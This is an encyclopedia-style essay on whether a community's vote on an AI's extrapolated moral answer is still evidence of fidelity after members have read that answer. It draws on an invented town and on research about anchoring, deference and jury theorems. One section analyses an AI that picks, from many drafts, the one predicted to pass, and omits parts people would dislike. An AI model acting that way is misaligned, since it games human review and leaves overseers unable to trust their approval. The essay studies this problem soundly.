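# Whether a community's approval can test an AI's moral answers once it has seen them

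## What it means to ask a community to approve an AI's moral answer

An AI system can learn a good deal about what a community thinks is right and wrong by studying judgements its members have already made. It can then extrapolate, which means working out what those known values imply for a moral question the community has never considered. The community's own members seem the natural people to check the result, and the simplest way to ask them is ratification, in which they are shown the extrapolated answer and asked whether they accept it. However, seeing the answer may itself cause them to accept it.

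Researchers first collect people's verdicts on particular cases, preferably with their reasons. From these, a model learns which considerations the community appeals to and which it tends to put first when they conflict. The model then has to apply the community's values to a case outside that record. People often do this for each other. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style Arbital article about an older proposal for superintelligent AI, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is only lemonade, so a helpful person brings that, guessing that the friend would want it if she knew what was in there.

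Ratification, in which a community approves an AI's moral answer after seeing it, is like a friend accepting a lemonade you guessed she would want. Her "yes, fine" is good evidence that you guessed right, because she knows what lemonade tastes like and has little reason to accept a drink she dislikes. A community facing a moral question about an unfamiliar technology may not know enough to judge the answer, and may have reasons to go along with one it disagrees with.

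### Fidelity and correctness

People who propose ratification want it to establish fidelity, the degree to which an extrapolated answer is supported by the community's own values rather than supplied by the AI. Fidelity is separate from moral correctness. If a community has always barred women from inheriting, an AI could faithfully extend that rule to online accounts, and every member could accept the extension without hesitation, but the answer would still be wrong. The opposite failure is an answer that is morally better than anything the community's values support, because the AI has brought in a value from somewhere else.

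Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its January 2026 document on how it wants Claude to behave. If there is a true, universal ethics that binds all rational agents whatever their culture, the company hopes Claude will follow it. If not, it hopes Claude will follow a consensus that would emerge from the "endorsed growth and extrapolation" of humanity's moral traditions. Only the consensus depends on approval, because people have to endorse the growth, so it matters a great deal what produced their endorsement.

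### An invented town and its question

In an imaginary town of a few thousand people, most residents agree about wills, consent and mourning. They think a will binds the family even when the family finds it inconvenient, and that where there is no will, the family should sort things out among themselves. They think nobody should speak for another adult without permission. They also think the household in mourning should choose the funeral, keep or burn the old letters, and decide who reads from them aloud. These are settled views, meaning judgements that most residents already hold and would give unprompted.

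A widow wants to sell her house. Her son has a program, trained on his dead father's messages, that writes the way his father wrote, and he suggests that it take part when the family discusses the sale. Nobody in their town has ever asked whether such software may take part in family decisions, so residents ask an AI that has learned the town's values.

Under answer A, the software may speak as a dead person only if that person consented. The AI can reach this answer from the rule about consent, because speaking in a man's voice is a way of speaking for him, and from the town's view of wills, which suggests that his authority does not pass at death to whoever finds it useful. Under answer B, the family may decide. The AI can reach this answer from mourning practices, because the messages are much like letters, and from the town's habit of leaving matters to the family when the dead person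 gave no instructions.

The two answers conflict only when the father never consented and the family wants the software anyway. That will be the usual case for some time, since few people who have already died ever faced the question. Both answers use the town's own values, but they differ over whether the software is more like a forged signature or a bundle of letters, and the town has no view on that.

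### Anchoring, persuasion and deference

Suppose an AI gives a community answer A with a page of reasons, and 70% of people accept it. Some would have given the same answer without seeing the AI's, after a minute's thought about consent. The others could have come to accept it in several ways.

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's answer to stay close to the one they saw first, whatever its merits. Ruth has no opinion about the software. She reads answer A first and adjusts it slightly, deciding that consent is required but that a widow should perhaps have some latitude. If she had read answer B first, she would have started from the family's authority and adjusted that instead, perhaps to "the family, unless he objected".

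Persuasion is a change of judgement caused by the arguments or wording presented. Tomas leaned towards leaving it to the family until he read the AI's comparison between the software and a forged signature, which struck him as exactly right. The comparison may have shown him something about his own view of consent. It may also just be a vivid phrase, and an equally skilled writer could have compared the software to reading a father's letters at his wake. The definition deliberately covers both cases because people disagree about whether they deserve the same treatment.

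Deference means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, rather than because you see why it is right. Karl knows that the AI has read every recorded judgement in the town and assumes that it understands the town better than he does. He votes yes without reading its reasons, and would also have voted yes if the AI had given answer B instead.

Real voters will show a mix of these three effects, but a rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would have to be removed for each to disappear. Tomas would not change his mind without the reasons and the phrasing. Karl would lose his ground for accepting the page if it came from an anonymous stranger. Ruth would drift towards answer A even if the page had no reasons and no author, as long as it came first.

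People can shift their moral judgements without hearing any argument. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating. One group then saw what share of forum users agreed and disagreed with them, without any reasons, while a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then answered again. In the group that saw the split, 15.9% of judgements weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3% in the control group. Seeing the split also made some people more confident. Of the judgements that had room to gain confidence, 25.9% did so after the display, compared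 with 8.6% in the control group.

This rules out persuasion by argument but does not distinguish between the other two explanations. Participants had committed themselves before they saw the display, so it was not strictly an anchor, and it may be reasonable to lose some confidence on learning that most people disagree. The influence also came from a human crowd, and a single answer from an AI could have a stronger or weaker effect.

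Anthropic accepts that people can reasonably defer to sources they cannot check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. Such deference fits badly with ratification, because the town holds the vote partly to find out whether the AI is reliable about the town's values, and Karl votes yes on the assumption that it is.

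The exposure effect is how much seeing the AI's answer changes the share of people who accept it. If 45 in 100 townspeople would have accepted answer A after working through the question on their own, and 70 accept it after reading the AI's page, the exposure effect is 25 percentage points. The town can't learn the 45 from the vote. To estimate it, the town would need blind elicitation, which means asking people for their own answer before, or without, showing them the AI's.

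### The Last Judge

Researchers have tried procedures of this kind with real participants, but the idea of having people check an extrapolated answer is older than the systems that make it practical. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed building a superintelligent AI to carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, wherever their wishes would then agree. This is an idealisation, meaning that it replaces people's actual values with those they would hold if they were better informed, more consistent or more reflective. In his small-scale example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a plain sense Fred wants B even though he chooses A.

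Yudkowsky graded extrapolations of what a person wants by their distance from the person's present self. An extrapolation is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, at medium distance if it would take long education and argument before it looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance if the person would find it incomprehensible. He thought that human beings dealing with one another should not go beyond short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, then in his view a friend should not override him by appealing to what Fred really wants.

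Ratification in effect tests for short distance. But the definition doesn't settle whether Fred agrees after an explanation because it brought out what he wanted all along or because it gave him a new want. This hardly matters with the diamond, since he can open the boxes and look, but the town has no such way to check whether the software is more like a signature or more like letters.

Yudkowsky considered another check for the AI itself. Before setting the system irrevocably in motion, the programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. He was not sure that a finished theory would call for such a judge, and in the same passage he doubted whether the past should have a veto over the future. Elsewhere in the essay he relied on the idea more, telling a worried correspondent that the Last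 Judge has to say yes first.

Approval is limited to a single bit so that nobody can use it to choose the outcome. As Yudkowsky put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." But an off switch can also steer the outcome if it is used enough times. If the first scheme for extrapolating failed, he would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Trying sixteen schemes in search of a good one would amount to 4 bits by the same calculation, and he strongly advised against it. Similarly, if the AI may redraft its answer until the town approves it, the process selects for whatever gets votes, so the final yes is weaker evidence of fidelity than a yes to the only draft.

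A Last Judge also has a different job from a voting community. The judge is there to catch a disaster, so the valuable output is a 0, which stops the project, while a 1 only lets it go ahead. Ratification relies on a yes vote, which requires more of the people who give it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that anyone understands extrapolation well enough for their acceptance of a particular procedure to mean much.

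Yudkowsky also worried about deference. He guessed that a system of this kind would hurt people if it argued with them or even showed its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies and might end up unable to answer a question without asking the machine. Showing a community an AI's reasons before it votes on the answer is roughly what he advised against.

### Why the check matters most where no settled view exists

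When people already agree on a moral question, there is little need for a community to approve the AI's answer, because researchers can compare the AI's answers with people's and count how often they differ. Researchers can't do this when people have no settled view, and the available evidence suggests that these are also the questions on which models differ most from the people they learned from.

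Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs 1,618 real dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, all from the same Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used. A language model first retold each post, and the researchers kept only the retellings that it never flagged as forum material, so that the models under test could not simply recall the original thread. For each dilemma they then asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, and measured the gap

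$$\Delta = \left|P_{\text{human}} - P_{\text{model}}\right|$$

where each $P$ is the share of verdicts that found the behaviour acceptable.

Across ten models, the gap was small where at least nine in ten people agreed, and it widened as agreement fell. In the most divided dilemmas, it averaged 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for a pool of different models. When people split 50 to 50, a gap of 0.3 means the models split 80 to 20. The largest possible gap at an even split is 0.5, which occurs when a model gives the same verdict every time.

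The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models invoked into 60 kinds. The ten most common among models made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common among people. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. In the invented town, a model that invoked autonomy this often would probably lean towards answer A, since consent is the value closest to autonomy, whether or not the townspeople give autonomy the same weight. All the values in its page of reasons would still be ones the town holds.

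These results are limited because the judgements come from one English-speaking forum and the models, including GPT-4o-mini and o1, are now several generations old. The study also measured disagreement rather than novelty. People on the forum had thought about each dilemma and reached different conclusions, whereas nobody in the town has thought about the software at all. In both cases, though, there is no settled view to compare the AI's answer with.

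Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by drawing up profiles of the values people invoke on each topic and prompting the models to judge by profiles sampled from them. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 further dilemmas that had played no part in building the list of values. Those dilemmas came from the same forum, though, and the profiles came from reasons people had already written about similar matters. The town has written plenty about wills, consent and mourning but nothing about software that speaks for the dead. From a profile of the town's values, the AI could learn how much weight the town gives each of these in familiar cases, but not which of them the new case falls under.

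## The view that seeing the answer makes approval worthless as a test

The town's record cannot settle whether the software is more like a forged signature or a bundle of letters, so the residents might hope to settle it by voting on the AI's answer. A sceptic would reply that people who have just read an answer, and a page of reasons for it, are inclined to accept it whether or not it follows from their values. The argument runs as follows:

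1. A test of fidelity must tend to come out differently for faithful and unfaithful answers.
2. Seeing an answer makes people more likely to accept it, whether it is faithful or unfaithful.
3. So a community that has seen an answer may approve it about as often when it is unfaithful as when it is faithful.
4. If so, the community's approval does not test fidelity.

Premise 1 is a general principle about evidence. A smoke alarm with a dead battery stays silent even when the house is burning, so its silence is no evidence that the house is safe. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, applies the same principle to science. If researchers keep a conjecture after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it, the conjecture has not passed a severe test. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, adds that a good test would probably have found the flaw if there was one.

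There is also good reason to believe that seeing an answer has some effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most AI systems trained and deployed with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anybody intends it. Premise 2 makes the further claim that the effect also helps answers that people's values don't support. An experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Researchers told a chatbot to make people who started out lenient about an immoral act judge it more harshly, and people who started out harsh judge it more leniently, without telling them it was doing so. The direction of the push depended on each person's initial numerical rating, not on what their values implied.

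Step 3 is qualified with "may", and premise 2 can't support a stronger claim. If seeing an answer raised acceptance of faithful and unfaithful answers alike but left a wide gap between them, approval would still be a decent test.

### How much an approval is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. For an approval, it is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{unfaithful})}$$

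and multiplying the odds of fidelity before the vote by this ratio gives the odds after it.

An invented example shows how much the gap matters. Two towns both start with a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1, that the AI's answer is faithful. The attentive town approves 95% of faithful answers and 20% of unfaithful ones. Its ratio is 4.75, so an approval raises the probability of fidelity to 4.75/5.75, or about 83%. The suggestible town also approves 95% of faithful answers, but it approves 80% of unfaithful ones. Its ratio is about 1.19, so an approval raises the probability to only about 54%.

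| | Attentive town | Suggestible town |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers approved | 95% | 95% |
| Unfaithful answers approved | 20% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 4.75 | 1.19 |
| Probability of fidelity after an approval | 83% | 54% |
| Probability of fidelity after a refusal | 6% | 20% |

Neither town approves every faithful answer, because people's moral judgements may vary with mood or passing circumstances. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested for this by asking the same participants ten times in two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney, changing only the order of the questions. It treats unstable responses as a possible source of misalignment between people and an AI trained on their judgements.

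Ratification cannot test fidelity at all only if the ratio is exactly 1, as it would be in a town made up entirely of people like Karl, who would have voted yes to either answer. In the suggestible town, ratification is still evidence of fidelity, though very weak evidence.

People can easily overrate a weak test when they already trust the AI. If the suggestible town had started out 90% confident in the answer because the AI had a good record on familiar questions, an approval would raise its confidence to 91%. Residents might then feel that the vote had confirmed the answer, when nearly all their confidence came from the record.

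### What a refusal is worth

In the suggestible town, a refusal lowers the probability of fidelity from 50% to 20%, a much larger change than an approval makes. If seeing the answer mainly turns refusals into approvals, that would explain the asymmetry.

Suppose the town judges 100 faithful answers and 100 unfaithful ones, and without any influence from the AI it would accept 80 of the faithful answers and 20 of the unfaithful. If reading the AI's page turns three in four refusals of either kind into approvals, the faithful answers gain 15 approvals and the unfaithful ones gain 60, which gives the suggestible town's figures of 95 and 80. The share of approved answers that are faithful falls from 80% to 54%. The refusals fall from 20 faithful and 80 unfaithful to 5 and 20, so 20% of refused answers are faithful in both cases.

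So a refusal is as informative as it was before, but the town refuses less often. Without the influence, the town would have refused 100 of the 200 answers. It now refuses 25 and approves most of the unfaithful answers.

A refusal can also show the AI what it got wrong. Sophie Bridgers, discussing a proposal in which people review a constitution written by an AI, wrote on behalf of her co-authors that disagreement could reveal values the AI had missed or exceptions people had failed to mention. If the town refuses answer A because it thinks a widow should have some latitude, the AI learns something about how the town weighs consent, but not that answer B is faithful, since the town might refuse that too.

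The asymmetry depends on why people refuse. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants whose moral answers differed from an AI's tended to think the model was wrong because it was under-trained, and one reread the question and decided that their own answer was more moral. Rereading the question is the sort of check that makes a refusal informative, whereas general suspicion of AI is not. If one town in five refused anything written by an AI and the rest behaved like the suggestible town, the towns together would refuse 24% of faithful answers and 36% of unfaithful ones, and a refusal would lower the probability that an answer was faithful only to 40%.

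### Why more voters do not help

Repeating a weak test can make it a strong one. Ten independent approvals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability of fidelity from 50% to 85%. The town has a few thousand residents, so it might be able to get a reliable verdict by combining their votes, even though each vote is weak evidence.

The Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785, gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, that each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the votes are independent. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right then rises towards certainty. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

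A secret ballot stops residents from copying one another, but it is not enough to make their votes independent in this sense, because they have all read the same page from the AI. If the page has misled Ruth, it has probably misled her neighbour too.

In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes, so votes are independent only given the evidence. A larger jury gets better at reading the evidence, but adding jurors doesn't change the evidence itself. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, that hair remains part of the evidence however many jurors consider it. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, where misleading evidence would lead even an ideal reader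 to the wrong verdict.

In ratification, the AI's page is the shared evidence and the verdict is on whether its answer is faithful. Let $q$ be the probability that the page would lead an ideal reader to the right verdict, and $M_n$ the probability that a majority of $n$ residents reads the page as an ideal reader would. The majority is right if both of these happen, or if neither does:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = qM_n + (1-q)(1-M_n)$$

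The table compares this with Condorcet's case. In the middle column, each resident has separate evidence and a 60% chance of being right. In the last column, they all read the same page, $q$ is 70%, and each has a 60% chance of reading it as an ideal reader would.

| Voters | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, one shared page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 54% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 69% |
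| No limit | 100% | 70% |

When the page is misleading, a large electorate is less likely to reach the truth than a single voter. One resident has a 40% chance of misreading the page and so reaching the truth by accident, but the chance that a majority of 101 residents will do so is about 2%.

The 70% figure may also be too high. In a courtroom, the evidence usually looks different depending on whether the defendant is guilty, but the AI writes a page in favour of its answer whether or not the answer is faithful. Dietrich and List allow evidence to be more misleading in one situation than in the other. For ratification, the dangerous situation is when the answer is unfaithful, and the page may then contain very little evidence of that.

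The town could look at the size of the majority instead. If faithful answers always got 95% of the vote and unfaithful ones always got 80%, a result of 80% would be a clear warning. But this works only if every page is equally persuasive. An unfaithful answer might get 95% because its page makes a vivid comparison with a forged signature, and a faithful one might get only 80% because its page is dull.

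Some jury models also include an opinion leader whose judgement the other voters copy with some probability, and for people like Karl the AI is that leader.

The town has one advantage over a jury. Courts tell jurors to ignore anything they learned outside the courtroom, but residents can draw on their experience of reading wills and burying relatives when they vote. What they know separately can still average out as Condorcet described, so the shared page does less harm if they use it alongside their own experience rather than in place of it.

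Asking more towns would not provide independent judgments if they all consulted the same model. *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, a forum post, argues that restating human values always reshapes them, and that the authority people give to AI lets a single model influence everyone's values at once. If this is right, ten towns could agree because the model had led them all to the same mistake.

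### Choosing answers for their predicted approval

So far the AI has written one answer and the town has voted on it. An AI that could predict the vote might instead write many drafts and show the town only the one most likely to pass. The residents would still vote on a single answer and would have no way of knowing about the other drafts.

This can ruin the test even in the attentive town, which approves only one unfaithful answer in five. Suppose an AI has misunderstood the town so badly that all its drafts are unfaithful. If it writes ten drafts, each with an independent 20% chance of passing, there is about an 89% chance that at least one would pass ($1 - 0.8^{10}$). An AI that understands the town will almost certainly have a passable draft too. If both can pick out the drafts that would pass, the likelihood ratio falls from 4.75 to about 1.12, even though the residents are as attentive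 as before. An approval then raises the probability of fidelity from 50% to only 53%. With three drafts, it would rise to 67%.

If developers reward an AI when communities accept its answers, training will favour anything that helps win acceptance, even if nobody intends it to. That includes fidelity, but also agreeable wording and leaving out parts that people would dislike.

Selection of this kind can also take away the residents' chance to refuse, because they can only object to something they notice. *Superintelligence 25*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises a related problem for people who review an AI's plans. If their values are too subtle for the AI to have learned properly, it probably can't point out the parts of its plan that they would reject.

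*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a purer case, in which the selection acts on the judge. Under a hypothetical rule, the mind produced by an extrapolation must approve of the procedure that produced it. This rule strongly favours a mind like "Dave", who approves of a procedure if and only if its result is Dave. His approval is no evidence that the procedure is good, because the rule would have excluded him if he had disapproved. An AI advising a town selects the answer and not the people who vote on it, but their approval loses its value for the same reason.

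The damage to the test depends on how many drafts the AI considers and how it chooses between them. The town's vote would remain a much better test if the AI ranked its drafts by how well they fitted the town's past judgements, without predicting the vote.

### The objection that all moral learning involves exposure

People get most of their moral views from others. Tomas learned from his parents that a will binds the family, and he probably accepted it because they told him. The objection is that if being exposed to an answer makes approval of it worthless, this also discredits the town's settled views, which are the standard the AI is supposed to be faithful to.

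This view is hard to answer by separating good influence from bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, but this leaves open how to classify influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. The LessWrong post *How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that there is no sharp boundary between manipulation and explanation. Even a well-meaning AI has to simplify, leave things out and emphasise whatever helps people understand, and a clever manipulator would do the same without saying anything false. A commenter replied that, by this reasoning, a teacher who wants a student to understand something would count as a manipulator.

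Another forum post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers two baselines for telling good counsel from manipulation. The first is what the person would want if the AI did nothing, but this would penalise an AI for telling people plain facts, since facts can also change what they want. The second is what the person would eventually conclude alone, with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. This may be closer to what people mean, but the town can't observe it.

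The sceptic doesn't need to draw this line, because the argument is about what approval is evidence of, and an influence can be good for people without making their approval a good test. Students who learned all their chemistry from one teacher will tend to agree with her about it. They may be much better off for having been taught, but an experiment would be a better way to check whether she was right than a poll of her students.

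The sceptic has to show that exposure caused Tomas's approval and also that an equally polished page would have persuaded him to accept an unfaithful answer about as easily. Evolutionary debunking arguments need a similar second step. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe these as arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that shows them to be epistemically defective. Explaining where a value came from isn't enough to establish this. There must also be some reason to think that we would hold the value whether or not it was correct.

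Approval can still be a useful test after some kinds of exposure. A student who accepts a theorem after reading the proof has been influenced by the proof, but she can check each line, and a bad proof would probably have failed somewhere. Her acceptance is therefore strong evidence for the theorem, even though she would never have thought of it herself. The forged-signature comparison that won Tomas over may have persuaded him as a proof does, by giving him reasons he could check, or as a slogan does, whether or not the answer was right. A swapped-answer test, which shows opposite answers to randomly chosen groups, could give the town some idea of which happened. Tomas can't find out by himself, because he has already read the page for answer A and it may affect how he judges answer B.

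## The view that being persuaded can be part of reflecting

Tomas changed his mind when he read on the AI's page that the software was like a forged signature. A defender of ratification can grant that the page caused the change and still count his approval as good evidence. Tomas already believed that nobody should speak for another adult without permission. He had never asked whether a program that writes like a dead man does that, and he might not have thought to ask even after a week of reflection. On this view, the page helped him see what followed from one of his own beliefs, as a good question from a friend might have.

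People often need this kind of help, because they can hold beliefs for years without comparing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three beliefs can't all be right. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would drop the third if he had to choose, but he has no reason to drop any of them until somebody points out the conflict. His earlier answers, though sincere, are therefore a poor guide to what his values imply.

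The same could be true of the town in the earlier example, where the AI's page persuaded another 25 in 100 residents to choose answer A. The sceptic suspects that the page misled them, but it may instead have drawn their attention to consent, which they had overlooked.

A defender would therefore reject the sceptic's premise that seeing an answer helps faithful and unfaithful answers alike. If residents weigh the reasons they read, good reasons should win them over to faithful answers and bad reasons should put them off unfaithful ones. The invented figures below compare a town that has seen no pages with two towns that have. In each town, the answer starts with a 50% probability of being faithful.

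| | No page | Page sways people regardless | People weigh the page's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful answers accepted | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful answers accepted | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 1.5 | 1.29 | 3 |
| Probability of fidelity after an approval | 60% | 56% | 75% |

In the last town, seeing the page makes approval a better test. But a researcher who measured the exposure effect on one faithful answer would find that it was 30 percentage points in both towns that saw a page, so they couldn't tell from the size of the effect whether people were reflecting.

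### How a new verdict can revise old ones

John Rawls gave the best-known account of this kind of reflection. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly and confidently with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either one, and she continues until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (Howell 2012) describes ordinary moral reasoning as the same back-and-forth, in which people accept the consequences of their principles but also change a principle when it turns out to have a repugnant consequence.

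Suppose the residents provisionally accept answer A because they think speaking in a man's voice requires his consent. One of them then asks about funerals, where the household decides who reads aloud from the dead man's letters, though he never consented to that either. The town could decide that families have been too free with letters and should stop reading out the private ones. It could find that conclusion absurd and give up answer A. Or it could notice that a reader repeats words the dead man wrote, while the software makes up new ones, and keep both its custom and answer A.

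In the first case, the new verdict has overturned one of the settled views the AI was working from. An AI's answer could therefore contradict a judgement in the town's record and still be faithful, if the town's other beliefs count against that judgement.

Rawls distinguished between tidying up the views one already has and considering the plausible alternatives along with the arguments for them. Norman Daniels developed this second, "wide" version, in which people also consider background theories, such as theories of what a person is. By that standard, someone who has heard no arguments has hardly begun to reflect, which is a reason to show the town some arguments. But ratification still falls short of the standard, because the AI's page gives arguments for only one answer.

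This flexibility means that an AI could talk the town into an unfaithful answer and call the result a revision. Reflective equilibrium gives some protection, because it must be possible to reject the new verdict. If residents sometimes turn an answer down because of what it would mean for their funerals, their acceptance of other answers is better evidence. It is also unclear how much weight to give the old judgements against the new verdict, since different ways of idealising people's values may weigh them differently.

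### Whether the past should have a veto

If reflection can overturn settled views, people who haven't yet reflected may refuse an answer they would later accept. Yudkowsky raised this worry about letting programmers inspect the extrapolated future before they started the AI he proposed. He imagined the America of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but others might be horrified that federal law had forced every state to accept what they saw as a few white people's opinion about whether black people were people. He thought even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to that.

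The abolitionist's own values conflicted on interracial marriage. He thought that black people were persons with a claim to freedom, which is hard to reconcile with forbidding them to marry whom they liked, but he was also disgusted by such marriages. If asked without preparation whether they should be allowed, he would have said no. Someone might have argued him out of that view one step at a time, and it is hard to see why his first answer would be a better guide to his values than a yes at the end of that conversation.

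However, the example is persuasive largely because modern readers think the America of 2000 was right about slavery and marriage, which is a matter of correctness rather than fidelity. The later members of a society that slid by small steps into accepting something terrible would also put their ancestors' horror down to ignorance. Almost any lasting change in values leaves behind people who approve of it, so their approval can't show which kind of change it was. The town has also had only a page of reasons and perhaps ten minutes to consider them, while Americans had two centuries of argument about race, and a war.

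Yudkowsky left open whether anyone should look at the outcome before the system is run, and thought either choice was a serious matter. He suggested in the essay that a distant future self should have a strong power to stop people from doing something they would regret, but should have to meet a much higher standard before they trust it when it tells them to do something whose point they can't yet see. On that principle, an argument the town only half follows might be enough reason to hold off using the software, but not enough to start using it.

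### Whether it is wrong to take moral answers on trust

So far the defence covers people like Tomas, who saw a connection between the answer and something he already believed. Karl never read the reasons, so he saw no such connection. Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with forming a moral belief the way he did.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", pure moral testimony. She had developed this position in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A person who trusts such a claim may come to know it is true, but she will usually lack moral understanding, which Hills treats as a set of abilities. Somebody who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons and supply the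 reasons for the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones.

People develop these abilities through practice, so they can't acquire them from testimony alone. Hills thinks the abilities matter because they help people judge the next case correctly and allow them to act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but in her view his action lacks moral worth. She doesn't object to moral advice that people assess critically for themselves. She also accepts that people whose own judgement is poor enough should simply do as a better judge tells them.

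Howell agrees that something is wrong with relying on Google Morals, an imaginary app that answers every ethical question correctly, but he doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains the problem. One of his characters, Ursula, lacks understanding and can't explain her moral judgements very well, but she is still admirable. She reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Another character, Sam, has written excellent dissertations both for and against utilitarianism, and he asks the app which side is true. If the app answers correctly, Sam has plenty of understanding, but something is still missing.

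Howell's explanation is that a belief acquired through deference bypasses the person's character. It may come without the feelings, motives and intuitions that would normally accompany it. It is also cut off from her other beliefs, so she may fail to notice that the only reasons for it would undermine another of her beliefs. This makes reflective equilibrium harder to reach. Howell places the shortcoming in her rather than in the act of deferring, which may have been the best thing she could do. Hills replies that a moral intuition can be just as isolated as a belief taken on trust, and that trusting a reliable person might be a first step towards a more integrated set of beliefs.

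Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that relying on other people's moral judgement poses any special problem. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more money from the richer set of parents, because they suspect that their own interests are biasing them. Other people ask a friend who is better at noticing unfairness, much as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays. Sliwa argues that further thought may do harm in such cases, because a biased person who keeps deliberating can talk herself out of good advice.

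Sliwa explains the disturbing cases in other ways. A man at a lake phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it means ruining his suit. It is disturbing that he needed to ask, but given that he did, phoning was the best thing he could do. In another case, a woman decides that eating meat is wrong because a friend says so. The problem there is that an equally trustworthy friend might have told her the opposite. The same problem arises outside morality, since the buyer of a disputed Monet can't settle whether it is genuine by picking one of the disagreeing experts. Sliwa's later paper, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, also challenges Hills's list of abilities. It argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that the list can't account for what people learn from first-hand experience.

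Karl's deference is fairly easy to defend by the standards of this debate. He has a reason to think that the AI knows the town's judgements better than he does. He is also asking what his existing values imply. Howell calls this derivative deference and compares it to asking a priest how to weigh honesty against honouring one's parents. He finds it less troubling than foundational deference, in which a person adopts a new value that doesn't follow from those he already had.

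But Karl's deference is derivative only if the AI worked from the town's values. If it added a value of its own, he has adopted that value without knowing it. The town was holding the vote partly to find out whether the AI had done this. If a second AI read the same record and reached answer B, Karl would be in the position of the Monet buyer.

### What a deferential yes is evidence of

Even if Sliwa is right and Karl has done nothing wrong, his yes is not evidence that the answer is faithful, because he would have said yes to answer B as well. The dispute over moral deference is mostly about what Karl gains or loses by deferring. Resolving it may not help the town work out what it can learn from his vote.

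Karl might have chosen his source carefully. Howell points out that a person can check an adviser on matters he understands and then defer to it on matters he doesn't. If Karl did this, his trust is based on evidence about the AI, but that evidence is the AI's record on familiar questions, which the town can examine without a vote. If Karl instead copied his neighbour Ruth after she had thought the question through, the town would be counting her judgement twice.

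People can read the reasons on the page without judging by them. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) attribute to Tobias Steinig the view that passing on reasons is argument or instruction rather than testimony. Jones and Schroeter think that people can take reasons on trust too. Karl might read the whole page and come to believe that the software is wrong because it resembles a forged signature, when his only ground for the comparison is that the AI made it. He could still truthfully tell a researcher that the reasons had convinced him.

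Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief rather than what first prompted it. If Karl learned that the AI had picked the comparison at random, he would have no reason left to believe it. Tomas can see the likeness for himself, so it wouldn't matter to him where the comparison came from.

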